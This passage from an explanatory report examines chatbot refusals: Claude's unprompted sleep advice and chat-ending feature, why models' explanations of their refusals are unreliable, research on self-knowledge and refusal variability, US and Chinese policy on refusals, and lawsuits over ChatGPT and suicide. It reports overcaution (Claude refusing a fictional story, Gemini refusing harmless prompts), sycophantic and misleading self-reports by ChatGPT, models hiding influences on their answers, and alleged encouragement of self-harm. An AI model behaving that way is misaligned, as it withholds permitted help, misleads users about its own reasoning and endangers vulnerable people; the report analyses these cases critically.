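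The published prompts contain no instruction about sleep either. The Opus 4.7 prompt of April 2026 asks Claude to care about a person's "mental and physical wellbeing", which could lead a model to advise rest. The website Noqta (2026) attributes the habit to this instruction and to the long conversation reminder, which it says repeats the wellbeing instructions. But the posted reminder doesn't mention rest, and Claude had similar wellbeing instructions in August 2025, well before most of these complaints. The published prompts don't rule out a hidden instruction. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

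Training is the more likely source. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Fortune that Claude had read thousands of books in which people need sleep and was repeating what people say in similar situations. That explains where the phrases came from, but other companies' models were presumably trained on many of the same books. One user quoted by Glitchwire said that it was "never a thing before 4.6", and *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained* also links the habit to Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic's later training of these models may have encouraged it. Training that rewarded care for users, or discouraged attempts to keep them talking, may also have rewarded sending them away. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, but McAllister's promise of a fix in future models suggests a trained habit, because the company could have removed a line from the system prompt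 within days.

Leo Derikiants, who heads a small AI laboratory, suggested another explanation to Fortune. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it may start to produce closing phrases such as "good night" as a conversation approaches that limit. This could explain some late-night cases, but not advice to stop that comes at the beginning of a session.

### The theory that Claude was saving computing power

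Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted them to log off because long chats are expensive. The theory has a sound starting point. A model needs the whole conversation to write each reply, so if every exchange adds *m* words, the total it reads over *k* exchanges is roughly

*m* × *k*(*k* + 1) / 2

If each exchange is 500 words and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, it processes about 2.5 million words in one conversation of 100 exchanges, compared with 275,000 in ten separate conversations of 10 exchanges. Anthropic would therefore save a lot of computation if users started new chats more often, though the saving is smaller once you account for stored results, which already spare it much of this rereading.

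Sending people to bed is a poor way to achieve that. The stored results help only if they come from a recent request. If a user sleeps for eight hours and then returns to the same chat, as Claude sometimes suggests, the system would probably have to process the whole conversation again, so finishing her work that night would have cost Anthropic less. The advice also prompts some users to argue with Claude about whether they are tired, which uses more computing power.

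Fortune dismissed the theory on other grounds, pointing out that Claude doesn't know how much a person has used it and that Anthropic had recently made a deal for more computing capacity. Neither point is conclusive, because a habit acquired in training wouldn't depend on knowing anyone's usage, and Anthropic had acknowledged only weeks earlier that demand was straining its infrastructure. A stronger objection is that Anthropic has far more effective ways to save computing power, such as usage limits or the lower default effort it had set for Claude Code in March. If developers who pay by use also get the sleep advice, as *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained* implies, Anthropic loses revenue whenever one of them follows it.

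### When Claude ends the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic also gave Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the ability to end a chat in its consumer apps, for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company developed the feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, the question of whether an AI system's interests could matter morally. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether they do, and described the feature as an easy precaution in case they do.

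Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic examined which tasks the model avoided and what it reported about its preferences. It found a strong aversion to harmful tasks, signs of "apparent distress" when users persisted with them, and a tendency to end such conversations in simulations where the model had the option. These findings don't show that Claude suffers. Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so one would expect it to avoid them and to write about them with distaste even if it felt nothing. The case for letting Claude end conversations is that doing so disrupts users little. Claude should do it only after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when a user asks it to end the chat. The user can start another chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

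VICE's *Claude AI Will Straight-Up End the Chat if You Start Losing It* instead presented the feature as a guard against "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot distort someone's sense of reality. It wrote that Claude would try to recognise a shift towards distress in the user, whereas Anthropic's announcement was about distress in the model. Anthropic had also told Claude not to end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so Claude should keep talking to some of the people VICE had in mind. The article quotes Anthropic's explanation about model welfare, but its headline implies that Claude ends chats with people who are becoming ill. A reader who later received a concerned message from Claude about her mental health could easily have taken it as a warning that Claude was about to end the chat.

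The published rules for ending a chat have since changed. The system prompt for Fable 5 let Claude use the feature after a single warning when someone became "abusive or unkind" to it, which sounds much less like a last resort. Willison (2026) noticed in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic had removed this passage from the prompt for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. When he asked Claude about the feature, it described a stricter procedure, with several attempts to redirect the conversation before a clear warning. It said these rules came from a separate block of instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the system prompt remain unpublished, although his evidence for this block was Claude's own account.

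## Asking a chatbot why it refused

When a chatbot refuses a request, many users ask why, and it usually gives a reason. The model often has no access to what caused the refusal, even though its reply reads like a person explaining a decision. In two cases from 2026, users argued with a chatbot about a refusal and came to believe that the company behind it had changed the rules.

### A story about aliens

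Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (July 2026) describes a writer's attempt to plan a short story with Claude Sonnet 5. In the plot, aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on the claims of some major religions. Claude declined, saying it was uncomfortable presenting something that affected a real religion as fact. The writer explained that this was fiction and that the aliens' evidence might turn out to be forged. Claude kept refusing and "seemed to think I was manipulating it", the writer recalled. When the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Claude worked through the story without objecting.

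If Claude had a fixed rule against such stories, it should have refused again when the writer started again. Starting again also removed Claude's earlier refusals from its input. A refusal tends to carry over into later replies, as Bing Chat's tone did in 2023, and a user who keeps insisting can look like someone trying to wear down a safeguard. This might explain why Claude seemed suspicious. The article mostly paraphrases the exchange, so readers can't check whether Claude accused the writer of anything.

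The writer suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the government, which had treated Fable 5 as a security risk. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had handled dozens of the writer's prompts, some of them sensitive, without refusing any. A company-wide tightening would probably have affected those models too, so differences in how Anthropic trained each model would explain the pattern better.

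### A gun shop's advertisements

The second case comes from an advocate, Williams (2026), who writes a newsletter called The Gun Writer. His article includes an "interview" with ChatGPT by a project of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He reports that Gennifer Hesseling, who runs an Ohio gun shop with her husband, had relied on ChatGPT for advertising copy, but in early October it refused to help her promote gold-plated Desert Eagle pistols.

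Hesseling asked when this had changed. ChatGPT replied that it had no verified date and couldn't tell whether a rule had changed or it had been inconsistent. When she told it to check again, it answered "I checked again", conceded that its earlier wording had been too broad, apologised for the inconsistent help, and said the restriction was on arranging sales or reservations. When she asked for the date again, it still had none, but now called its earlier help inconsistent with the limits it was "required to follow now". In the later interview, ChatGPT first said it couldn't promote any firearm sale, then withdrew this as too broad.

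Williams's explanation is that OpenAI changed its firearm policies on 29 September, the day after the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety published recommendations for AI companies. OpenAI did update a policy that day, but the policy, *Commerce policies* (2026), governs which products merchants can list in ChatGPT's shopping features. It doesn't cover help with writing an advertisement.

The firearms rule in that policy wasn't new either. Copies hosted outside openai.com, which are slightly weaker evidence than the official page, show that the version OpenAI published on 14 April banned "Firearms, ammunition, and firearm accessories" from its shopping features, and that the version it dated 11 May had the same line. In September OpenAI added bans on supplements, hazardous chemicals and bought followers, among other things, but didn't change the firearms line.

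OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, a separate document, come closer to Hesseling's request. They prohibit using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", and one could read "procurement" as covering help with selling guns. But that text dates from 29 October 2025, eleven months before the refusal. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026), from a service that tracks such documents, shows the same text on 21 October 2026 as in July, though the service's automated checks had not confirmed the October capture.

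So no published rule on guns is known to have changed that week, though OpenAI may have altered an unpublished instruction or a classifier. It had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so Hesseling may have been talking to a different model from the one she used over the summer. Her claim that ChatGPT once did this kind of work is believable, because SHOT Business' *Does ChatGPT Belong in Your Business* (2024) prints part of a pitch for a new handgun that ChatGPT wrote on request.

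Groups other than Everytown were also pressing OpenAI. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Gun Violence Prevention Task Force Press AI Executives on Chatbot Safety* (2026), members of Congress had written to the company about chatbots and gun violence on 4 June. OpenAI had faced demands from several directions for months, so almost any change in ChatGPT would have come soon after one of them.

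### What a model can know about its own refusal

| Possible cause | What the model has to go on |
|---|---|
| System prompt or injected reminder | The text itself, while it is part of the conversation |
| Safety training | Trained habits, but no record of how it acquired them |
| Classifier or router | Usually nothing, because a separate program decides |
| Yesterday's model or settings | Nothing, unless a saved chat or a web page describes them |
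| Published policy | Whatever it learned in training or finds on the web |
| Chance | No record of the other replies it could have given |

OpenAI acknowledges much of this in its account of the Model Spec. It says the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has information about "what safeguards exist outside the model". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists such safeguards, including classifiers, blocklists and other automated systems that look for content breaking the company's rules. If one of these systems stops a request before the chat model receives it, and the user then asks the model why it refused, any reason the model gives is a guess, because it did not make the decision.

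ChatGPT's most reliable statements in the gun case were about public documents. It gave the correct dates for both of OpenAI's policies and described "public materials I found", so it had probably searched the web for pages that anyone could look up. When it wrote "I checked again", it could at most have reread its instructions and the conversation, or run another search, although the phrase sounds as if it had looked at internal records.

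### How well models explain themselves

Researchers have tested models' self-knowledge in several ways, and the results are mixed. The study closest to these two cases is *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which tested whether models could predict their own refusals before answering. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) measures accuracy with a statistic called *d*′:

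*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model predicts a refusal when it goes on to refuse, and the false-alarm rate is how often it predicts one when it goes on to answer. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance.

The models' overall *d*′ ranged from 2.4 to 3.5. A model in that range is right about 88% to 96% of the time if it errs equally in both directions. On requests near the boundary of what the models refuse, *d*′ fell by 40% to 75%. For a model that started at 3, *d*′ would drop to between 1.8 and 0.75, and accuracy would fall from 93% to between 82% and 65%. Users are most likely to ask about borderline refusals, because the reason for refusing a clearly dangerous request, such as help with a bomb, is obvious to most people.

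Predicting a refusal is also easier than explaining it. A model could predict well just by having read a lot about what chatbots refuse. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews the evidence on self-prediction. Some models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that behaviour, which suggests they have some access to information about themselves that other models lack. But in a test of language judgements, similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage.

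Explanations do carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of itself helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and corrected 11.0% to 36.5% of the wrong predictions, so nearly two-thirds of the errors remained even for the best model.

Models also leave out factors that researchers know influenced their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a hint about the answer in the question. The models used the hint but acknowledged it in their written reasoning less than half the time. Similarly, in experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

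Models can sometimes detect their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by inserting the internal pattern for a known concept into a model while it was running and checking whether the model could report the concept. The models sometimes reported it accurately, but not consistently. Noticing an inserted concept is also very different from knowing why a company's software declined an advertisement.

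A chatbot's explanations for a refusal may be most trustworthy when they are about text the model can see. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats one kind of self-report as mimicry of how people talk about themselves, but accepts another as introspection in a limited sense because the model reasoned step by step about words it had just written. By that standard, a chatbot that quotes an instruction from its system prompt is more credible than one that says it felt uncomfortable.

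*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to explain which system prompts would change whether it refuses. One prompt described the user as an assistant for a children's homework programme, and another as a certified sex-education teacher. The training data contained hardly any cases where the prompt turned an answer into a refusal, so the model never learned to report this kind of change, which is the kind a puzzled user wants explained.

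*Self-CTRL* (2026) treats a model's description of how it handles requests as informative only if it predicts what the model then does. Claude's stated reason in the alien story case failed this test, because a stable policy based on discomfort about real religions would have applied equally in the second conversation.

### How chance resembles a new rule

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 20% of the time and nothing about it ever changes. A user who tries the prompt three times in separate chats will get the same outcome every time only if all three are refusals (0.2³ = 0.008) or all three are answers (0.8³ = 0.512). In the remaining 48% of cases, the results are mixed. If *p* is the chance of refusal and *n* the number of tries, the chance of mixed results is

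1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Refusal rate | 2 tries | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% |

The order of the results can then look like a change in policy. If 1,000 people try the 20% prompt on Monday and again on Tuesday, about 160 will get an answer and then a refusal, and another 160 or so will get the reverse. The first group has reason to think that the company tightened its rules overnight, and the second that it relaxed them. The first group is probably more likely to post about it.

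Long-time users can make this mistake too. A shop owner who sends one request a week to a model that refuses 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one refusal in 50 weeks. The first refusal will probably follow months of successful requests, so it will look like a change in the model's behaviour. Hesseling's refusal could have been of this kind. Her repeated questions don't count as new trials, because the first refusal was still in the conversation when ChatGPT answered them.

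Models do sometimes respond differently to the same harmful prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models the same 876 harmful prompts, 20 times per prompt, varying the random numbers used to generate the responses and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. The possible outcomes were refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced more than one of these outcomes. For one model, a single try matched the most common outcome 92.5% of the time.

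Replies varied most where the harm was debatable. In one analysis, a prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies agreed. By this measure, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A story that might offend believers is closer to the copyright requests. But Larsen tested much smaller models than Claude or ChatGPT, so the rates may not apply to them. Some of the apparent variation also came from the AI model that classified the replies.

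The Android Authority writer later retested Claude in about six chats, mostly with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The writer met real pushback in only one, whereas earlier it had seemed to happen in every second conversation. But even if Claude still pushed back in half of all chats, six chats would produce at most one pushback about 11% of the time. The writer also changed models and presumably subjects between chats, so the test can't show whether the apparent improvement came from a change at Anthropic or from luck.

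### How apparent confessions arise

The wording of a question also affects the answer. A user who asks "Why did OpenAI order you to hide this?" has already assumed that OpenAI gave such an order and wanted something hidden. The model generates its answer as a continuation of text that contains this assumption, and its training has rewarded agreeable answers. It therefore often agrees, especially when it has no information that contradicts the accusation. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too agreeable.

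In the exchanges Williams published, ChatGPT wrote "You're right" to Hesseling three times. It agreed that it had done such work before, that she had been right to point out the history, and that she had relied on it for over a year. It may have had access to her earlier chats, but it may equally have been repeating what she had just written, in which case its agreement added no evidence to her own account.

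ChatGPT's answers in the interview shifted slightly in the same way. When the interviewer asked whether Everytown had played a role, ChatGPT replied that it had found no public evidence of this. When the interviewer then asked whether it *thought* Everytown had played a role, ChatGPT called it possible that the group's advocacy was "part of the broader conversation", although it had received no new information. It did repeat that the timing established no connection, which was more careful than the surrounding article.

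Users can also mistake a generic explanation for an admission. In *Has OpenAI and ChatGPT Joined the War Against Americans 2nd Amendment Rights*, an undated and apparently older post from the ammunition seller Ammunition Depot, an employee describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of a rack of rifles. ChatGPT refused, citing its guidelines, which it said came from a "broader consensus among developers, researchers, and societal norms". The employee took this as a sign of possible anti-gun bias at OpenAI. But when his boss asked for a picture of an ammunition can overflowing with cartridges, ChatGPT attributed the failure to unspecified "issues". The two similar requests failed on the same day with different explanations, so at least one explanation may have been wrong.

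Asking again doesn't reliably expose a bad explanation. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model's explanations can vary between identical runs, just as its answers do, and asking for an explanation may itself influence the model's decision. A user who keeps asking may therefore get several different explanations to choose from, and people seldom share the uninteresting ones.

A screenshot of a confession rarely shows the earlier messages, the user's saved instructions, the model's name or the number of attempts, which a reader would need to judge it. A user could have told the chatbot beforehand to admit to censorship. Even a genuine screenshot proves only that the model wrote those words. Williams did better than most by printing the questions along with the answers.

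On 20 October, Townhall's *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (2026) broadened the claim, presenting the Hesseling case as "perhaps evidence" that AI companies were giving in to political pressure on gun rights. The columnist disclosed that ChatGPT had answered his own questions about guns and even recommended suppressors for him to buy, which is hard to reconcile with its statement to Hesseling that OpenAI's rules restrict help with lawful firearm purchases. However, he had asked for advice as a customer, whereas Hesseling, a dealer, had asked for an advertisement. He still concluded that he had no reason to doubt her story. He was probably right that ChatGPT had refused her request, but he couldn't determine the cause from her experience.

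### Better evidence

The easiest improvement is to repeat the trial, entering exactly the same prompt in several new chats with memory switched off and noting the date and model each time. If a model used to refuse a prompt 20% of the time, five refusals in a row would be strong evidence of a change, because the chance of that happening at the old rate is 1 in 3,125. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A tester would need about 80 trials before the change and 80 after it to distinguish a refusal rate of 20% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence.

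Hardly any user has 80 trials from before a change, so someone has to collect them in advance. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks models' refusals over time using more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. The tests showed that refusals differed between models and changed over time. The system's developers warn that safe completions make this monitoring harder, because a program that counts refusals can miss an answer that leaves something out without saying so.

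Users can settle some disputes in minutes by checking old copies of policies. For example, they can use the April text of OpenAI's shopping rules to check the claim that OpenAI introduced its firearms ban the day after Everytown's report. Companies also announce some changes. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI said it would restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers, even when a question seemed harmless, and set firmer limits for all users on reconstructions of past mass attacks. Such announcements name the subject and the people affected, so users can compare them with the refusals they received.

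The company has the best records of an individual refusal and can check which model answered, what instructions it had and whether a classifier intervened. ChatGPT's most useful suggestion to Hesseling was to send OpenAI's support staff the refusal and examples of its earlier help, and ask them to explain the difference.

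## "Censorship": refusals in political debate and company policy

A user who calls a refusal "censorship" objects to someone else deciding what people may read or write. In February 2024, a dispute over Google's image generator made that objection a political issue in the United States, and by 2025 it had influenced federal purchasing rules. During the same period, bereaved families sued OpenAI because they believed ChatGPT had refused too little.

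### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of February 2024, Google let its chatbot Gemini generate images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and many were angry that it apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. A headline in Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said that Gemini "refuses to show pictures, achievements of white people".

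A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google's search business, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range makes no sense, such as soldiers of a particular army in a particular year. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

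Gemini therefore produced the Nazi soldiers by changing the request and carrying it out, not by refusing. Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group", and no evidence has shown otherwise. But general caution doesn't explain why Gemini refused requests for white people in particular. It may have learned to associate that phrase with racist requests, in which case a precaution against racism would have produced unequal treatment by race. Google never confirmed this. The critics also had a point about the diversity tuning, which Google had chosen deliberately without telling users.

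### From complaint to federal rules

Critics called Gemini "woke", a word for concern about racial and social injustice that opponents of such concern use to mean left-wing orthodoxy. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies to request records and ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech through AI. The letters did not establish that any such pressure had worked.

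On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 and told the audience that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The text of the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, begins with examples of one unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and "another" that refused to celebrate white people's achievements while doing so for other races. The order attributes these faults to two models, but the press had reported both as faults of Gemini.

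Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and they can meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents. Gemini's undisclosed tuning would have broken this rule, though it might have complied if Google had published it.

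The order doesn't mention weapons, self-harm or crime, so it neither protects nor forbids refusals on these subjects. On any ordinary reading, declining to explain how to build a bomb isn't a partisan judgement. But the order doesn't define "ideological", and the only refusal it describes is an example of bias. The text would also allow an official to argue that a model fails to be truth-seeking when it declines a factual question about poisons.

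The order applies only to government purchases and expresses reluctance to regulate what models do in the private market, so it gave ordinary ChatGPT users no right to an answer. Critics at Brookings, a research institute in Washington, asked whether the order was "an invitation to discriminate", since it reversed the previous administration's emphasis on preventing unlawful discrimination by AI.

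On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to request four things from every vendor: its acceptable use policy, a technical summary such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more information can also ask about "the type of outputs restricted via content moderation and safety filters". The memo mentions safety filters only as something a vendor may have to disclose, and it doesn't distinguish filters on political subjects from filters on bomb-making.

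It suggests a test that could distinguish political bias from rules applied to everyone. A vendor can give a model pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics, such as requests for speeches for and against gun control. If the model writes only one of the speeches, it is treating the two sides differently. Refusing to give anyone bomb instructions shows no such difference, however many other requests the model refuses.

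The Washington Examiner reported that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their models (*OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*). OMB's memo, however, lists such results among the extra items that an agency may request. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

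### A proposed ban on refusals

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy from, went much further with a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would prohibit an AI system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and would allow the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose".

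The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* took this to mean that a vendor's safety rules could not block lawful government work, and traced the wording to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* also noted the similarity. Anthropic had argued in court that the military's demand for "all lawful use" would remove the company's bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government had banned Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, and had little to do with annoyed users or DEI.

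The draft also stated that the ban on refusals did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. Suppose an employee at a public health agency asked about lethal doses for a poisoning guide, and the assistant refused. The vendor would have had to remove the refusal if it came from a system prompt or a classifier, but could have left it in place if it came from safety training, even though the employee might have read the same sentence in both cases.

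In the same draft, GSA also required vendors to report within seven days any change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". It evidently wanted to know when a model became less safe, even though the draft barred models from refusing to answer because of the vendor's own policies.

The law firm Ward & Berry objected in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies" and that vendors can't cleanly separate safety mechanisms built in during training. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups warned of a "critical governance gap" and asked GSA to narrow the clause so that it would not undermine civil and human rights protections.

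GSA published a new draft in June. One legal alert, Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), reported that the ban on refusals had been removed, but another, Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026), listed a "no refusals" requirement among the remaining obligations. The first alert is probably right, since it describes the deleted provision exactly. A third, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), also found that GSA had pulled back from the sweeping licence.

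GSA's final clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026, is also milder on bias. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend their use at any time.

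GSA's phrase clearly covers a paragraph of political commentary added to a table of unemployment figures, but it is less clear whether an unrequested warning about stereotypes would count. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She worried that the phrase could become a euphemism for refusing to work with a company because of its model's output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for "political weaponization", though some remained.

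The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Its October 2026 guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a disputed output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may also ask about content moderation and safeguards, as they may under the budget office's memo.

### Whether "censorship" is the right word

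People who call refusals censorship can point out that a handful of companies run the assistants most people use. When one of them restricts a subject, hundreds of millions of people lose help with it on the same day. Users often can't read the rule, as with Anthropic's hidden limit in Fable 5 and the unpublished parts of its system prompts. People generally know when a government has banned a book, but a chatbot that partly complies with a request can leave them unaware that anything is missing.

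State pressure strengthens the case for calling refusals censorship. A company that changes its model's answers to keep a federal contract is doing what officials want, even if no law requires it. This weakens the usual reply that a private company may decide what its product does. The same concern applies to Trump's order, which was meant to stop ideological interference but gives officials a reason to examine what models write about race and sex. Both parties in Congress have pressed AI companies about their models' answers. Jordan suspected the companies of suppressing speech, while the members of the Gun Violence Prevention Task Force who wrote to OpenAI in June 2026 worried about what chatbots might tell violent people.

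One argument against calling refusals censorship is that they deny the user a service without silencing her. When ChatGPT declines to write an article, she can still write and publish it herself, ask another company's assistant, or run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on her own computer. Many refusals also have nothing to do with opinion. Conservatives and socialists are both refused when they ask how to make a nerve agent.

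Being able to use another assistant is a weaker answer to the charge of censorship when all the companies refuse the same things, or when a person's employer or school provides only one. Refusals also sometimes concern opinions. When GPT-4 refused to answer poll questions in June 2023, it withheld the model's views, not the user's, so "censorship" is a poor description. The word fits better if a model will argue for one side of a controversy but not the other.

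China is a clearer example. Its rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Under a 2024 technical standard for testing compliance, a company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on.

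The Chinese standard therefore penalizes over-refusal as well as under-refusal, which no American rule does for consumer chatbots. A model that refused to answer whenever anyone mentioned the government would fail. In early 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became known abroad for declining to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In China, the state decides which political subjects a model must avoid, the law binds every provider serving the public, and users can't legally turn to a domestic competitor for the missing answer. Few refusals by American chatbots meet even one of these conditions. American officials have noticed the difference, since the budget office's memo lets agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with another government's regulations.

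### Lawsuits over too few refusals

While politicians were complaining about refusals, the most serious legal claims against OpenAI were about answers it should have withheld. In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued the company. They claimed that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before his death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Users who call a chatbot lobotomized make the opposite complaint, that its maker has added restrictions.

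OpenAI conceded in a blog post, quoted by The American Bazaar, that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". This suggests they are less reliable for a teenager who confides in a chatbot for months. OpenAI announced its safety router and parental controls a week after the lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) linked the announcement to a growing number of reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide or violence or had failed to intervene.

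The Decoder reported on a later case, in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas who died in July 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had responded approvingly to his suicidal thoughts for hours and had shown a crisis line only once. QuiFinanza's *ChatGPT è cambiato* reported that seven new lawsuits in November concerned four deaths and three people who said that conversations with ChatGPT had harmed their mental health. By March 2026, OpenAI was warning investors about 14 such cases in California, according to InsideHook. These are allegations, and the number of cases indicates OpenAI's legal risk but doesn't measure how often ChatGPT contributes to a death.

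Liability gives a company a reason to refuse even when harm is very unlikely. If *p* is the chance that an answer leads to a serious harm, *L* what that harm would cost the company, and *c* the cost of annoying a user, then a company that cares only about money does better to refuse when

*p* × *L* > *c*

As an invented example, suppose a lost case costs a company 10 million dollars and an unnecessary refusal costs it ten cents in lost business. Refusing would then save money whenever the risk of losing a case exceeded one in 100 million. To avoid one lawsuit, a company might therefore turn away thousands of novelists, who would have little to sue over. This calculation assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, but a refusal can also drive a person in crisis away from help.

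Child-safety groups and lawmakers want stronger protections for minors. In 2025, California's legislature passed a law requiring certain chatbots to direct minors who express suicidal thoughts to emergency services. OpenAI then adopted principles for users under 18, developed with the American Psychological Association, that put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with the chatbot's other functions, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on graphic violence and romantic or sexual roleplay for users it believes are minors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teenagers in ChatGPT*, the advocacy group Common Sense Media still found that the teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

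### Looser and tighter rules at OpenAI

OpenAI has responded to these pressures by relaxing some limits and tightening others, sometimes in the same month.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A new Model Spec tells models to engage with controversial subjects and not avoid them | Looser |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT starts sending emotional messages to more cautious models | Tighter |
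| October 2025 | Sam Altman promises erotica for verified adults | Looser |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant arrives with a promise of fewer refusals and less moralising | Looser |
| March 2026 | The company drops its adult chatbot | Tighter |
| October 2026 | The company announces new limits on conversations about violence | Tighter |

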